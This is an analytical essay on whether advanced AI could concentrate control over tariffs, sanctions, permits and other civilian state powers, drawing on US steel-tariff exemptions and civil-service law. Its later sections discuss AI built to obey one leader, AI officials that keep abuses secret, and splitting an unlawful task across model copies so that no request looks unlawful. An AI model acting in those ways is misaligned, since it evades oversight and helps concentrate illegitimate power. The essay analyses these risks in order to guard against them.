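# Whether advanced AI could concentrate control over trade, diplomacy and other non-military instruments of state power

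## The civilian instruments of state power and what concentrating control over them means

The civilian instruments of state power are the non-military means by which a state gets its way at home or abroad: tariffs, sanctions, export controls, treaties, taxes, permits, visas and regulation. Many people share control over them. A legislature passes the law, a leader or minister makes decisions under it, officials apply it case by case, and courts hear complaints. Control is spread out partly because governing takes so much skilled work. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do much of that work, which might leave control with fewer people.

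In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that AI could let a US president control the whole executive branch, which until now has been too large for anyone to direct closely. The international version of this worry is that a state with much better AI might bargain, sanction and regulate so effectively that other states had to accept its terms. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

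### The instruments

American strategists usually sort state power into diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments, or DIME for short. O'Connor (2025) called it a widely used mental model in the US Defense Department, and *DIMET* (McGiffin, 2025) gave working definitions. Diplomacy produces treaties and alliances through negotiation and relationship-building. The informational instrument is the gathering, control and use of information, for instance to influence foreign audiences through cultural exchanges. Military power is the threat or use of armed force. Economic power works through trade, finance and aid, with incentives such as development grants and penalties such as sanctions.

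It is more useful to treat AI as something that may change how well the older instruments of power work, and how many people it takes to use them, than as an instrument itself. McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, wants to add technology as a fifth instrument, but then a state with more AI would have more power by definition, whether or not the AI helped it win a trade negotiation.

DIME is also a list for foreign policy, so it leaves out most of what a state does to its own residents. *Economic Statecraft* (McMaster and Grotto, 2025) is somewhat broader. It defines economic statecraft as the pursuit of geopolitical objectives with economic power, and sorts the tools into import policies, export policies, incentives for domestic industry, and control over payment systems. The import policies cover people as well as goods, and the industrial incentives include tax, permitting and environmental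 rules. A full list has to include taxes, permits, visas and regulation even when they affect no foreign state, because a leader can also use them there to reward and punish.

The main civilian instruments in the United States are roughly as follows. The statutes and agencies for the economic tools come mostly from *Gears of National Economic Power*, a guide by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

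| Instrument | Example | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | A 25 percent duty on certain steel imports from 2018 | President, Commerce Department, Customs |
| Sanctions | Blocks on more than 18,000 people, entities and jurisdictions | Treasury, State Department |
| Export controls | Licences for goods with both civil and military uses | Commerce Department |
| Treaties and trade agreements | The agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA) | Trade Representative, Congress |
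| Investment screening | Security review of foreign purchases of US firms | An inter-agency committee, President |
| Aid and credit | Grants to countries that commit to democratic governance | Millennium Challenge Corporation |
| Information | Cultural exchanges | State Department |
| Taxes and subsidies | Tax credits for batteries with American content | Treasury, Energy Department |
| Permits | Permission to build on wetlands | Environmental agencies |
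| Visas | Refusal of entry to corrupt foreign officials | State Department |
| Regulation | Duty of banks to report suspicious transactions | Treasury |

Control is therefore scattered even inside one government. McMaster and Grotto describe tools spread across dozens of agencies. They regard this as a defect and want the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council to coordinate a single strategy. That is a normal response to agencies working at cross purposes, but agencies that have to take part in a decision can also object to it.

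Some of the people a state depends on do not work for it. McMaster and Grotto point out that sanctions and export controls operate mainly by deterring intermediaries, such as a bank that declines a transfer or a manufacturer that turns down an order. An AI system in a ministry could draft the sanction, but the bank would still have to act on it.

### One tariff from statute to port

The American steel tariff of 2018 shows how many people can be involved in a trade decision. Congress holds the constitutional power over duties and foreign commerce and has delegated parts of it to the president, including through Section 232 of the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*. Under Section 232, any department head or interested party can ask the Secretary of Commerce to investigate whether imports of an article threaten to impair national security, and the Secretary can also start an investigation unprompted.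 The Secretary must notify the Secretary of Defense at once, consult him and other officials, and report to the president within 270 days. The president then has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and 15 days to put the decision into effect. He must send Congress his reasons in writing within 30 days of deciding. Congress gave itself a special procedure for cancelling such a decision, but only for petroleum.

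The process ends if the Secretary finds no threat to national security, so in principle the investigation can block a tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026), the government opened 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995 and found a threat in eight. The first Trump administration completed seven and found a threat in six, though the president disagreed about one of those, uranium. In the second Trump administration, all nine investigations that had ended by September 2026 found a threat. These counts don't show whether the department now picks stronger cases or the required finding no longer restrains a president who wants the tariff. The latter is possible because the Act doesn't define "national security" and directs officials to weigh the economic welfare of domestic industries as well.

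In March 2018 the president issued a proclamation that put 25 percent on certain steel products. It also directed Commerce to exempt steel that American mills did not make in sufficient quantity or quality, and gave the department ten days to issue a procedure. At the port, an importer enters each shipment under a ten-digit code from the US tariff schedule, and Customs and Border Protection checks the entry and collects the duty. For exempt shipments Customs relied on six pieces of information from Commerce, according to GAO's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.)

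Most of the labour went into the exemptions. Mirror Metals, which imports stainless steel with special finishes, filed 63 requests between October 2022 and March 2024, and the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Mirror Metals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) gives their history. On each form, the company had to give the tariff code, the chemical composition, the quantity in kilograms, the delivery time and the reasons why no American product would do. Three domestic steelmakers objected. The company rebutted the objections, and one objector, Outokumpu, answered the rebuttals. The International Trade Administration, an office within Commerce, read the exchange and recommended denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another office there, agreed and wrote memoranda explaining why. In August 2026 the trade court sent the denials back to Commerce. Outokumpu had mostly repeated that the steel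 was a "standard product" it could make in Alabama, and Commerce had accepted this without the support its own rules required.

Commerce denied Seneca Foods' eight requests, reconsidered them after the U.S. Court of International Trade returned the case, and denied them again. In *Seneca Foods Corp. v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the denials and declined to reweigh the evidence or to reject Commerce's choice among reasonable readings of it. The Court of International Trade also sided with Commerce in *Prysmian Cables and Systems, USA, LLC v. United States* (2026). Judges in these cases ask whether the department followed its rules and gave adequate reasons, and they leave it to the department to decide whether an exemption is a good idea.

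Courts can constrain the executive more when it is doubtful that a statute authorises its actions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs. *A Whirlwind Year For Trade Sets Up A Consequential Steel Summit* (Price, 2026) notes, however, that the administration soon imposed new tariffs under other statutes. In May the trade court ruled one of the replacements unlawful and ordered refunds for the businesses that had sued, according to Talking Points Memo's *Court Permanently Blocks Trump’s Newest Tariffs, Orders More Tariff Refunds*.

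The Commerce Department had a very large number of tariff exemption requests to process. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* examined the department's records from March 2018 to November 2019. Commerce missed its own time guidelines in 60,049 of 76,412 decisions, according to audit figures quoted by a member of Congress in Vote Smart's *Walorski Statement on GAO Report on Section 232 Tariff Exclusion Process*. About two-thirds of requests eventually succeeded, and Commerce rejected 19,000 before reaching a decision because the paperwork was wrong or incomplete, according to IMPO's *US Companies Faced Delays, Hurdles in Seeking Tariff Relief*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, blamed thin staffing and high turnover among evaluators. Simple cases later sped up, and GAO found that requests without objections took about 45 days, based on data to June 2021.

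In February 2025, the president ended the exemption process for steel by proclamation but kept the tariff. The tens of thousands of case files had been needed only to spare particular importers from it. A government that lacks the staff to make such distinctions can drop them and keep a cruder measure. The officials' labour limited how finely a president could distinguish between firms much more than it limited whether he could impose a tariff.

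The Commerce Secretary, a court or Congress could have stopped the tariff. The Secretary could have done so by finding no threat, though the president can dismiss the Secretary. A court could have blocked it if the president had exceeded the statute, and Congress could have blocked it by passing a law, probably over a veto. Analysts, customs officers, lawyers, rival steelmakers and importers all had work to do, and any of them could have delayed or spoiled a case, but none of them could have blocked the tariff.

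### Principals, agents and discretion

Economists and political scientists describe such chains in terms of principals and agents. A principal gives a task to an agent, but the agent usually knows more about the work and may want something else. A president who orders generous exemptions for small manufacturers cannot read 76,412 files to check whether officials are granting them. He can appoint people he trusts, write tighter rules, audit a sample or punish failures, but all of these take effort and leave gaps.

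The same relation holds between Congress and the president, the president and the Secretary, and the Secretary and the analyst. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, is also an agent in this older sense, and its aims may likewise differ from those of whoever gave it the task.

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose how, or whether, to apply a rule or an order. Some of it comes from loose wording, such as "satisfactory quality". In the Seneca case, Commerce counted the foreign supplier's delivery time from the date of the exemption request, though the company had ordered the steel months earlier. That choice hurt the company, but the court found nothing in the rules against it. Limited resources create more discretion, because an office that cannot pursue every case has to choose among them.

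Distance from the top also limits a president's control over the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, writes that career officials can slow down, misinterpret or quietly resist an unwelcome order, but often they just do not know what the president wants. He estimates that even a studious president has attention for 20 or perhaps 30 issues, while a workforce of nearly 3 million makes the other decisions. He repeats Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office ordering "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened.

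Taking discretion away from officials does not abolish it. When the steel exemption process ended, the analysts lost theirs and the president kept his.

### What "advanced AI" means

Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of the computer-based work of a skilled official or adviser, including long tasks, and can run in many copies. The number of copies matters as much as their skill, because a department that could run ten thousand copies of a competent AI exemption analyst for a week would clear its backlog without having to recruit, train or persuade any staff.

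The government systems that Rozenshtein lists each do one part of a job in bulk, whereas an AI agent that took over tariff exemptions would have to handle a case from the application to the finished memorandum. With Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for analysing video, 20 people can do what once took 2,000. FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office of the Trump administration, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

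In October 2025, Rozenshtein said he expected AI to manage several weeks of research without supervision by 2030 at the latest. He also claimed that his argument requires only existing tools or those of the next few years. That claim is more plausible for some parts of his argument than for others. Existing tools can plainly sort emails, but this is weak evidence that they or their near-term successors could decide a contested steel exemption, which involves chemistry, delivery dates and rounds of rebuttal.

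### Reach, centralisation and dominance

"Concentration of power" can refer to at least three things, and AI could affect them in different directions.

**Reach** is the extent to which a state can observe what people and firms do, decide how to respond, and enforce its decisions. It can be measured as the share of cases covered by a rule that the state can act on. Each case must pass through all three stages, so the other two limit the gain from improving any one. Suppose customs officers notice 60 percent of misdeclared shipments, have time to decide half of those, and collect the duty in 80 percent of the cases they decide. They act on 24 percent of the total (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). An AI system that let them decide every case they noticed would double that to 48 percent. After that, only better detection or collection would raise the share further.

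**Centralisation** is how few people within a state decide how it uses its instruments. It can be measured by counting the people whose refusal would stop a decision, or delay it enough to matter, and whom the leader could not replace first. A judge with secure tenure counts fully. A Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss counts for less, and one analyst among hundreds counts for very little unless many colleagues refuse too. The measure is rough because an official's weight depends on how quickly the leader can find a replacement.

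**Dominance** is one state's ability to impose terms on others that they cannot refuse without unbearable harm. About 70 percent of Canada's exports go to the United States. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, the United States put duties on roughly $20 billion of Canadian goods, or 5.5 percent of what Canada sells there, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Eases US Tariffs On Canadian Imports Ahead Of Midterm Elections*. Canada has gone into a technical recession, to which earlier American tariffs contributed. The United States has strong leverage over Canada but not dominance, because the two governments had no deal in October.

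A state can make refusing its demands more damaging if it controls a chokepoint, which is a good, service or network that others need and that one state can cut off. China processes nearly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, McMaster and Grotto report, and it restricted exports of them to Japan during a maritime dispute in 2010. The United States can shut foreign banks out of dollar payments. Neither country gained this power through AI, so anyone who claims that AI will create dominance has to explain what it adds to mines, markets and currencies.

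A state could greatly extend its reach without becoming more centralised by giving a dozen independent agencies excellent software. The end of the steel exemptions was nearly the opposite, since a proclamation alone was enough to reduce the number of people who had a say in who paid.

Rozenshtein draws a related distinction between the scope of a president's power and his control over how it is used. Four of his five mechanisms expand scope: emergency powers, near-total enforcement of the law, saturation of public debate with government messages, and national-security systems too secret and opaque for outsiders to check. The other, which he calls a cognitive proxy, would increase control by using software to apply the president's predicted preferences to decisions he never sees. Scope corresponds roughly to reach, and control to centralisation. Rozenshtein is most alarmed by the combination,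 because one person could then use the wider powers across every agency at once.

His subject is the American constitution, so his scheme does not cover dominance over other states. The work is a lecture, which he calls a first draft of research with his colleague Nicholas Bednar. He supports the mechanisms with examples and invented scenarios, but does not test experimentally whether a cognitive proxy would work.

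### Coups and efficiency

A coup is an illegal seizure of the top office, usually by soldiers or other insiders. Control can become concentrated without such a seizure. Rozenshtein warns of a constitutional autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code", with every step defensible under existing doctrine. A coup can also happen without concentrating much control, because the people who seize a presidency may depend on the same ministries and slow officials as the president they removed.

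Efficiency is harder to separate from concentration of control. An office becomes more efficient when it makes the same decisions with less labour and the same people can still refuse. If Project Maven's ratio held in a civilian office, 20 analysts would replace 2,000. Little would change politically if the other 1,980 had only measured and copied. But if the leader had needed their willingness, replacing them would also remove many possible refusals, perhaps without anyone intending it. Rozenshtein wants governments to use AI and expects it to make services faster and less biased. The difficulty for him is that the same purchase can both improve efficiency and remove those possible refusals.

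### Three cases

A customs system that only classified goods more accurately would extend the state's reach. It could recover substantial sums, since GAO has estimated the duties that importers may owe because they used steel and aluminium exemptions invalidly. Centralisation would not increase as long as officers could overrule the system, importers could appeal, and nobody outside customs could quietly adjust it. The last condition would be easy to neglect. A change to a manual has to be read and applied by thousands of officers, some of whom will notice an odd instruction, whereas an office that can retune a classifier can change the practice of every port overnight.

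Rich countries might share a negotiating tool with poor ones, so that a small delegation can read long drafts and work out what an offer is worth. This would probably reduce dominance only a little. A government that understands its alternatives can refuse bad terms more easily, but understanding an offer does not enlarge its own market. The tool could also increase dominance. McGiffin observes that a state projects technological power when others must rely on its systems to function, and a delegation that cannot negotiate without a foreign server has acquired a new chokepoint. The president of the poor country may also find that he can do without his trade ministry, which would increase centralisation at home even if dominance between states fell.

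In the last case, a model decides every tariff exemption according to a leader's preferences. Reach rises because the model clears the backlog. Centralisation rises steeply because the analysts and the two reviewing offices no longer take part in the decisions. If the model also grants more exemptions to goods from cooperative countries, the state gains more leverage abroad.

Some of this can happen without AI. In October 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections, the administration exempted some Canadian plywood, paper products and machinery from tariffs. Susan Collins, a Republican senator in a hard race in Maine, said she had secured exemptions for goods that her state's farmers need, the Free Press Journal reported. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, then demanded records of exemptions that he alleges benefited the president's donors, according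 to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Investigates Trump’s Tariff-Exception Grift* (2026). New tariff proposals in November again spared most servers, smartphones and chips from outside China, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reported. In *Tariffs Don’t Drain the Swamp—They Fill It*, Packard, DeLuca and Carrillo Obregon (2026) granted that a rules-based process would help somewhat but argued that "the problem is the discretion itself".

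These exemptions all covered whole categories of goods, which is about as much detail as a leader and a few advisers can handle. With an AI model, a leader could exercise the same discretion over individual importers and shipments.

Court review might not catch it. The trade court sent back the Mirror Metals denials because Commerce had not addressed the company's evidence, and the appeals court let the Seneca denials stand partly because Commerce had analysed them in detail. A capable model could write a detailed analysis for any outcome within the reasonable range, and do it for 63 requests as easily as for one. This is an inference from cases about human officials, and judges might be more suspicious of a machine's reasons. Courts can also have officials questioned, but it is unclear who could usefully answer for a model. In April 2026 the trade court ordered Customs and the Bureau of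 Industry and Security to sit for depositions in a refund case, according to International Trade Insights' *Section 232 exclusions*.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the case for expecting AI to concentrate control over civilian instruments has five premises:

1. Using these instruments now takes many officials' work and consent, and AI could supply the work without the consent.
2. AI could let a leader direct an administration closely, including decisions that the leader never sees.
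3. This would hold for real instruments, such as taxes, tariffs, sanctions and treaties, with their missing information and unwilling counterparts.
4. Political leaders would hold the resulting control, and it would not pass to the AI systems or to the firms that supply them.
5. Legislatures, courts and citizens would not offset it.

The steel tariff complicates the first premise. When a broad measure is enough for a leader's purposes, the need for officials' consent has never constrained leaders much. AI adds little to a leader's power in those cases, but far more when the leader wants to target particular people or firms.

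Not every outcome requires all five premises. A state can gain reach even if its leader never learns to direct officials closely, because better detection and faster decisions help whoever is in charge. Dominance over other states depends mainly on whether AI improves real instruments, and much less on who controls them at home. Lasting centralisation under a political leader requires all five premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If the premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. They are probably not independent, since AI good enough to direct an administration would likely cope with real instruments too, and that raises the figure. Each premise can also be partly true. A leader who gained close control over only exemptions and visas would still have power over a great many people.

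## Officials as a check on leaders, and whether AI would remove it

An official who thinks an order is wrong can refuse it, carry it out slowly, resign, leak it to a journalist, or testify about it to Congress or a court. Refusal and delay withhold labour, so they work best when the leader needs that labour and cannot quickly replace it. One person can inform outsiders through leaks or testimony even if every colleague complies.

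Officials have both selfish and principled reasons to resist. *AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) notes that federal employees are legally protected if they refuse to break the law, and may be prosecuted under a later president if they break it. (O'Keefe and Winter work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.) Officials also bring to their work political and moral commitments that no president chose for them.

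### Officials who spoke up and officials who complied

In Operation Fast and Furious, agents of the federal firearms bureau let suspected traffickers buy weapons in Arizona, hoping to trace the guns to Mexican cartels. O'Keefe and colleagues list it among the scandals exposed solely because employees spoke up. By then the guns had left the shops, so the disclosure led to accountability but did not prevent the harm. Their other examples are the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, Abu Ghraib and the Snowden leaks. These all come from war or intelligence, so they are weaker evidence about officials who handle taxes or tariffs.

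Staff can also object while a plan is still pending. In late 2025 senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security told the leaders of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to submit a plan to halve its staff, although FEMA supervisors objected. The cut never happened, and in September 2026 a judge ruled the plan unlawful because Congress had left staffing decisions to FEMA after Hurricane Katrina, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). The judge mentioned the supervisors' objections in her opinion, but it is hard to credit those objections with the outcome because the unions had sued and both the department and FEMA had changed leaders in the meantime.

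Officials at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, complied with an abuse. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025 they gave 20 people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to at least 14 systems, most of which held personal information. In October 2026 a federal judge, Denise Cote, ruled that this had violated the Privacy Act, as MeriTalk reported in *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. OPM had bypassed its own security procedures and had not shown that DOGE needed the access. Some of the 20 became system administrators before finishing mandatory security training, and the agency's career database administrators temporarily lost their access. OPM later found no evidence that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems.

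Cote thought that OPM's rules had been adequate but its officials had not followed them. She wrote that the effectiveness of any law "depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them".

Cases like these can't show how often officials resist, because nobody can count the orders that staff quietly talked a minister out of or the abuses that went unreported.

### Dismissal law in late 2026

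Officials are less likely to resist a leader who can dismiss them without giving a reason. American lawyers divide federal officials into principal officers, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent; inferior officers, who hold significant authority under a principal officer's supervision; and ordinary employees.

The main recent case on principal officers is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that this limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone,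 so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

The same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*. The president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In October the Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left in place a ruling that Congress can't restrict the removal of the board's members, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* explained.

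Lawyers still disagree about whether the decision applies to lower-ranking officials. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argued that the soundest reading confines it to principal officers, because the majority neither cited nor overruled the separate precedents that let Congress protect inferior officers and employees from removal. But Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." Bednar asked whether that covers a border agent who seizes drugs or a clerk who denies a disability claim. Justice Sotomayor complained in dissent that the majority had ignored the question.

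Several lower courts have since ruled against the administration. In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected its claim that the Civil Service Reform Act, which restricts dismissals, usurps presidential power. He wrote that accepting the claim would upset the constitutional balance (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge let an immigration judge contest a dismissal based on Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has sided with the president on immigration judges. The full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agreed to review two of those cases (Law360, *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*).

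A case about Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, shows how a procedural rule can protect an official. Congress had required an advisory board to approve any removal of the director, Michael Abramowitz. The president had dismissed six of the board's seven members and not replaced them, so nobody could give that approval. In November an appeals court upheld an order keeping Abramowitz in his post, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). The judges found the rule compatible with *Slaughter* because the president can still choose the board. To remove the director, he would first need to appoint new members, probably with the Senate's consent.

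On 3 June 2026 the president also made about 8,000 career officials at-will employees, whom an agency can dismiss without giving a reason. About 4,000 political appointees, out of some 2 million government workers, could already be dismissed this way, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The new category, Schedule Policy/Career, covers senior staff, including people who write regulations and lawyers who help set agency policy, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. The Office of Personnel Management had first estimated that it would cover 50,000 posts. Officials said in June that they had no plans to add more, but by August the State Department was looking for further posts to convert, according to Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will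 workers* (2026).

| Officials | Examples | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of departments | Commerce Secretary | President can dismiss at will |
| Members of commissions with executive power | Federal Trade Commission, National Labor Relations Board | President can dismiss at will |
| Federal Reserve governors | Members of its Board | Dismissal only for cause |
| Inferior officers | Immigration judges | Courts still deciding |
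| Senior career staff in policy posts | Regulation writers | About 8,000 at-will, with lawsuits pending |
| Other career employees | Tariff analysts | Dismissal only for reasons such as misconduct, with a right of appeal |

Even employees who win in court may not get their jobs back. Bednar describes a case in which Judge William Alsup found that the administration had unlawfully dismissed thousands of probationary employees but did not order them reinstated, because they had found other work and their agencies had changed. Most employees must also go to the Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court, and the board hears whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation as well. *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders*, published in the National Law Review, warns that after *Slaughter* a president threatened by a disclosure could replace the board's members with loyalists.

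OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said whistleblower protections still cover the 8,000 and there would be no loyalty tests. The main federal employees' union expects people to keep quiet anyway, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Surveys suggest fear had spread well before the June order. Bednar cites one in which 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024 the figure was 72 percent. The questions were worded somewhat differently, and different kinds of people may have answered, but a drop of nearly 50 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

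### The loyal AI workforce

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make officials' cooperation unnecessary. They note that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives each of these people a little power and means the leader has to earn and keep their allegiance. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the same work, and its developers could make it loyal to one person. The leader could then replace the staff, including the supporters who had helped him until then.

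They imagine a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign and newspapers protest, but the judiciary, under pressure, lets the project go ahead. The resignations only speed up the replacement of officials with AI. A strike has the same weakness if software can do the strikers' jobs.

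The argument requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as public administration and strategic planning, and the report acknowledges that today's systems do not. Someone would also have to make the AI loyal, and the institution would have to use it. The report focuses mainly on illegal seizures of power and treats the military case as the most worrying. But the argument about civil servants also applies without a coup, because a president who stayed in office lawfully could use the same AI workforce to grant permits to his supporters and audit his opponents.

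O'Keefe and colleagues make a more moderate claim about AI in the executive branch. They expect AI officials to resist less than human officials, because they have no career to protect, no conscience and no fear of prison. Unless the law requires otherwise, they expect builders to optimise AI officials to obey their superiors, and ultimately the president. They also expect AI officials to expose less, because builders will design them to keep government secrets. Politicians who know this may assign them their most controversial work.

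Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are less pessimistic about what would happen by default. They expect pressure to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms, especially because such systems would attract a lot of scrutiny, but they fear that leaders will overcome it. The disagreement is partly about whether public scrutiny would have much effect without a statute behind it. The DOGE episode is a bad sign because officials opened the systems even though a statute and internal procedures already existed.

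Replacing officials with software would make abuses less likely to be exposed, even if nobody built a loyal machine. Suppose an abuse needs the work of 200 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one discloses it is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If software replaced 99 percent of them, the ratio in the Project Maven example, two would remain and the chance would fall to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and real officials influence one another, but it is clear enough that involving fewer officials lowers the chance of disclosure. A government could also cut the number of people who know about a programme simply to save money.

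Replacing officials with AI could also let a leader overcome a refusal more quickly. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, compare the civil service to ballast, because its size and continuity slow any change of course. Replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, whereas an administration could swap one AI system for another far more easily. They suggest that changing a single prompt could redirect a welfare programme towards one group. An office that cared about mistakes would still need to test the change, but a leader who wanted to hurt a particular group might not care much about them.

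### Whether AI could refuse

Developers could instead build law-following AI, which is designed to refuse unlawful actions even when its user orders them. Forethought recommends that they write this rule into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into the terms on which they serve governments. It also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow the rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power.

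If it worked, an AI system's refusal to carry out an unlawful order could be stronger than a human official's. Copies of the same model will mostly respond the same way, so a whole office could stop at once, with no colleague to take over the work. Developers can also test a model in ways that no government can test its staff, such as giving it the same unlawful order a thousand times with small changes of wording. But the leader would have only one model to retrain or replace, unless a supplier's contract could prevent that.

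The rules would also fail to cover many abuses of civilian instruments. A ban on helping someone seize power might cover the cancellation of an election, but a model would be unlikely to apply it to decisions on 63 tariff exemptions for a company whose owner had annoyed the president. A duty to follow the law would help more, but where the law leaves officials discretion, as it did in the steel cases, a model could use that discretion against disfavoured importers without breaking any rule.

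Someone must also decide what the law is. In *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, Lewis (2026), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, describes an administration that claims this authority for the president. According to Lewis, it holds that employees must be responsive to the president even when they believe he is flouting the law, because he can determine what the law means. It has also replaced lawyers who disputed its interpretations. Under such an administration, a model that treated the government's official legal opinions as authoritative would follow the law as the president saw it. If the model relied on its own reading instead, a software company's training methods would help decide which policies a government could carry out, and few elected leaders of any party would accept that.

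A model may also have too little information to recognise an unlawful order. A leader could ask one copy to list importers, another to find their political donations and a third to rank their applications, and each request might look innocent. Human officials may also see only part of a task, but they talk to one another and remember earlier jobs. Developers could give models a shared record of related tasks, but this would give more systems access to sensitive files.

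O'Keefe and colleagues raise the research questions of whether designers could make government AI report abuses to Congress automatically, or comply with subpoenas without waiting for permission, but they don't propose either. If either is feasible, AI officials would keep abuses secret only if the government chose to procure systems that did. I expect a narrow version, such as a complete log that inspectors can read, to work best, because a model that wrongly flagged an abuse and sent tax files to Congress would itself cause harm.

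### Compliance and obstruction among human staff

AI should be compared with the civil service as it is, and human staff often comply. The president has also made resistance harder without AI. Lewis counts 200,000 departures from the federal workforce in the first eight months of the second term. New guidance made adherence to the president's policies the most important factor in senior managers' performance reviews. More than 70,000 job advertisements asked applicants how they would advance the president's priorities, until a court blocked the question in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

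Leaders can already get a compliant workforce through purges, but the work suffers because experienced people leave along with disloyal ones. Bednar cites evidence that whether a president achieves his agenda depends more on the administration's capacity than on its control over staff. Today a president who dismisses half an office loses much of what the office could do. He would lose much less if a capable AI could replace those staff, so purges would become more attractive. This seems a better reason for concern than the idea that human officials reliably stand up to abuse.

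Officials also obstruct lawful policy. The National Law Review reported in *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* that OPM's rule creating Schedule Policy/Career aims to let agencies quickly remove staff who intentionally subvert presidential directives. Kupor argues that because voters elect the president but not the staff, employees must be willing to carry out his lawful orders. Lewis writes that Trump left office in 2021 frustrated by opposition inside his own government. That complaint is reasonable for a president of either party whose staff stall a policy that voters chose.

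The strength of this objection depends on how officials resist. There is no obvious reason why delay would hold up bad or unlawful orders more than good ones. Officials who refuse to break the law, or who report someone who has broken it, target abuse much more directly. A government could therefore use AI to clear backlogs without weakening this check much, provided that enough people with secure jobs could see what the systems were doing and say no.

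### How much official work AI does now

In April 2025 the president's budget office told every agency to use AI more and remove barriers to its use. A year later the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Agencies classified 445 as high-impact, meaning they can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55.

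These figures don't measure how much work AI does, because one entry might be a tool for a single office and another a system that thousands of people use every day. Growth is also hard to judge. Schneier and Sanders put the number disclosed under the Biden administration at more than 2,000, but the two counts may not have used the same definition. Schneier and Sanders also mention AI that assesses disaster damage for FEMA and AI that looks for fraudulent billing in federal health programmes. These systems help officials notice things, but they don't replace an official who could refuse an order.

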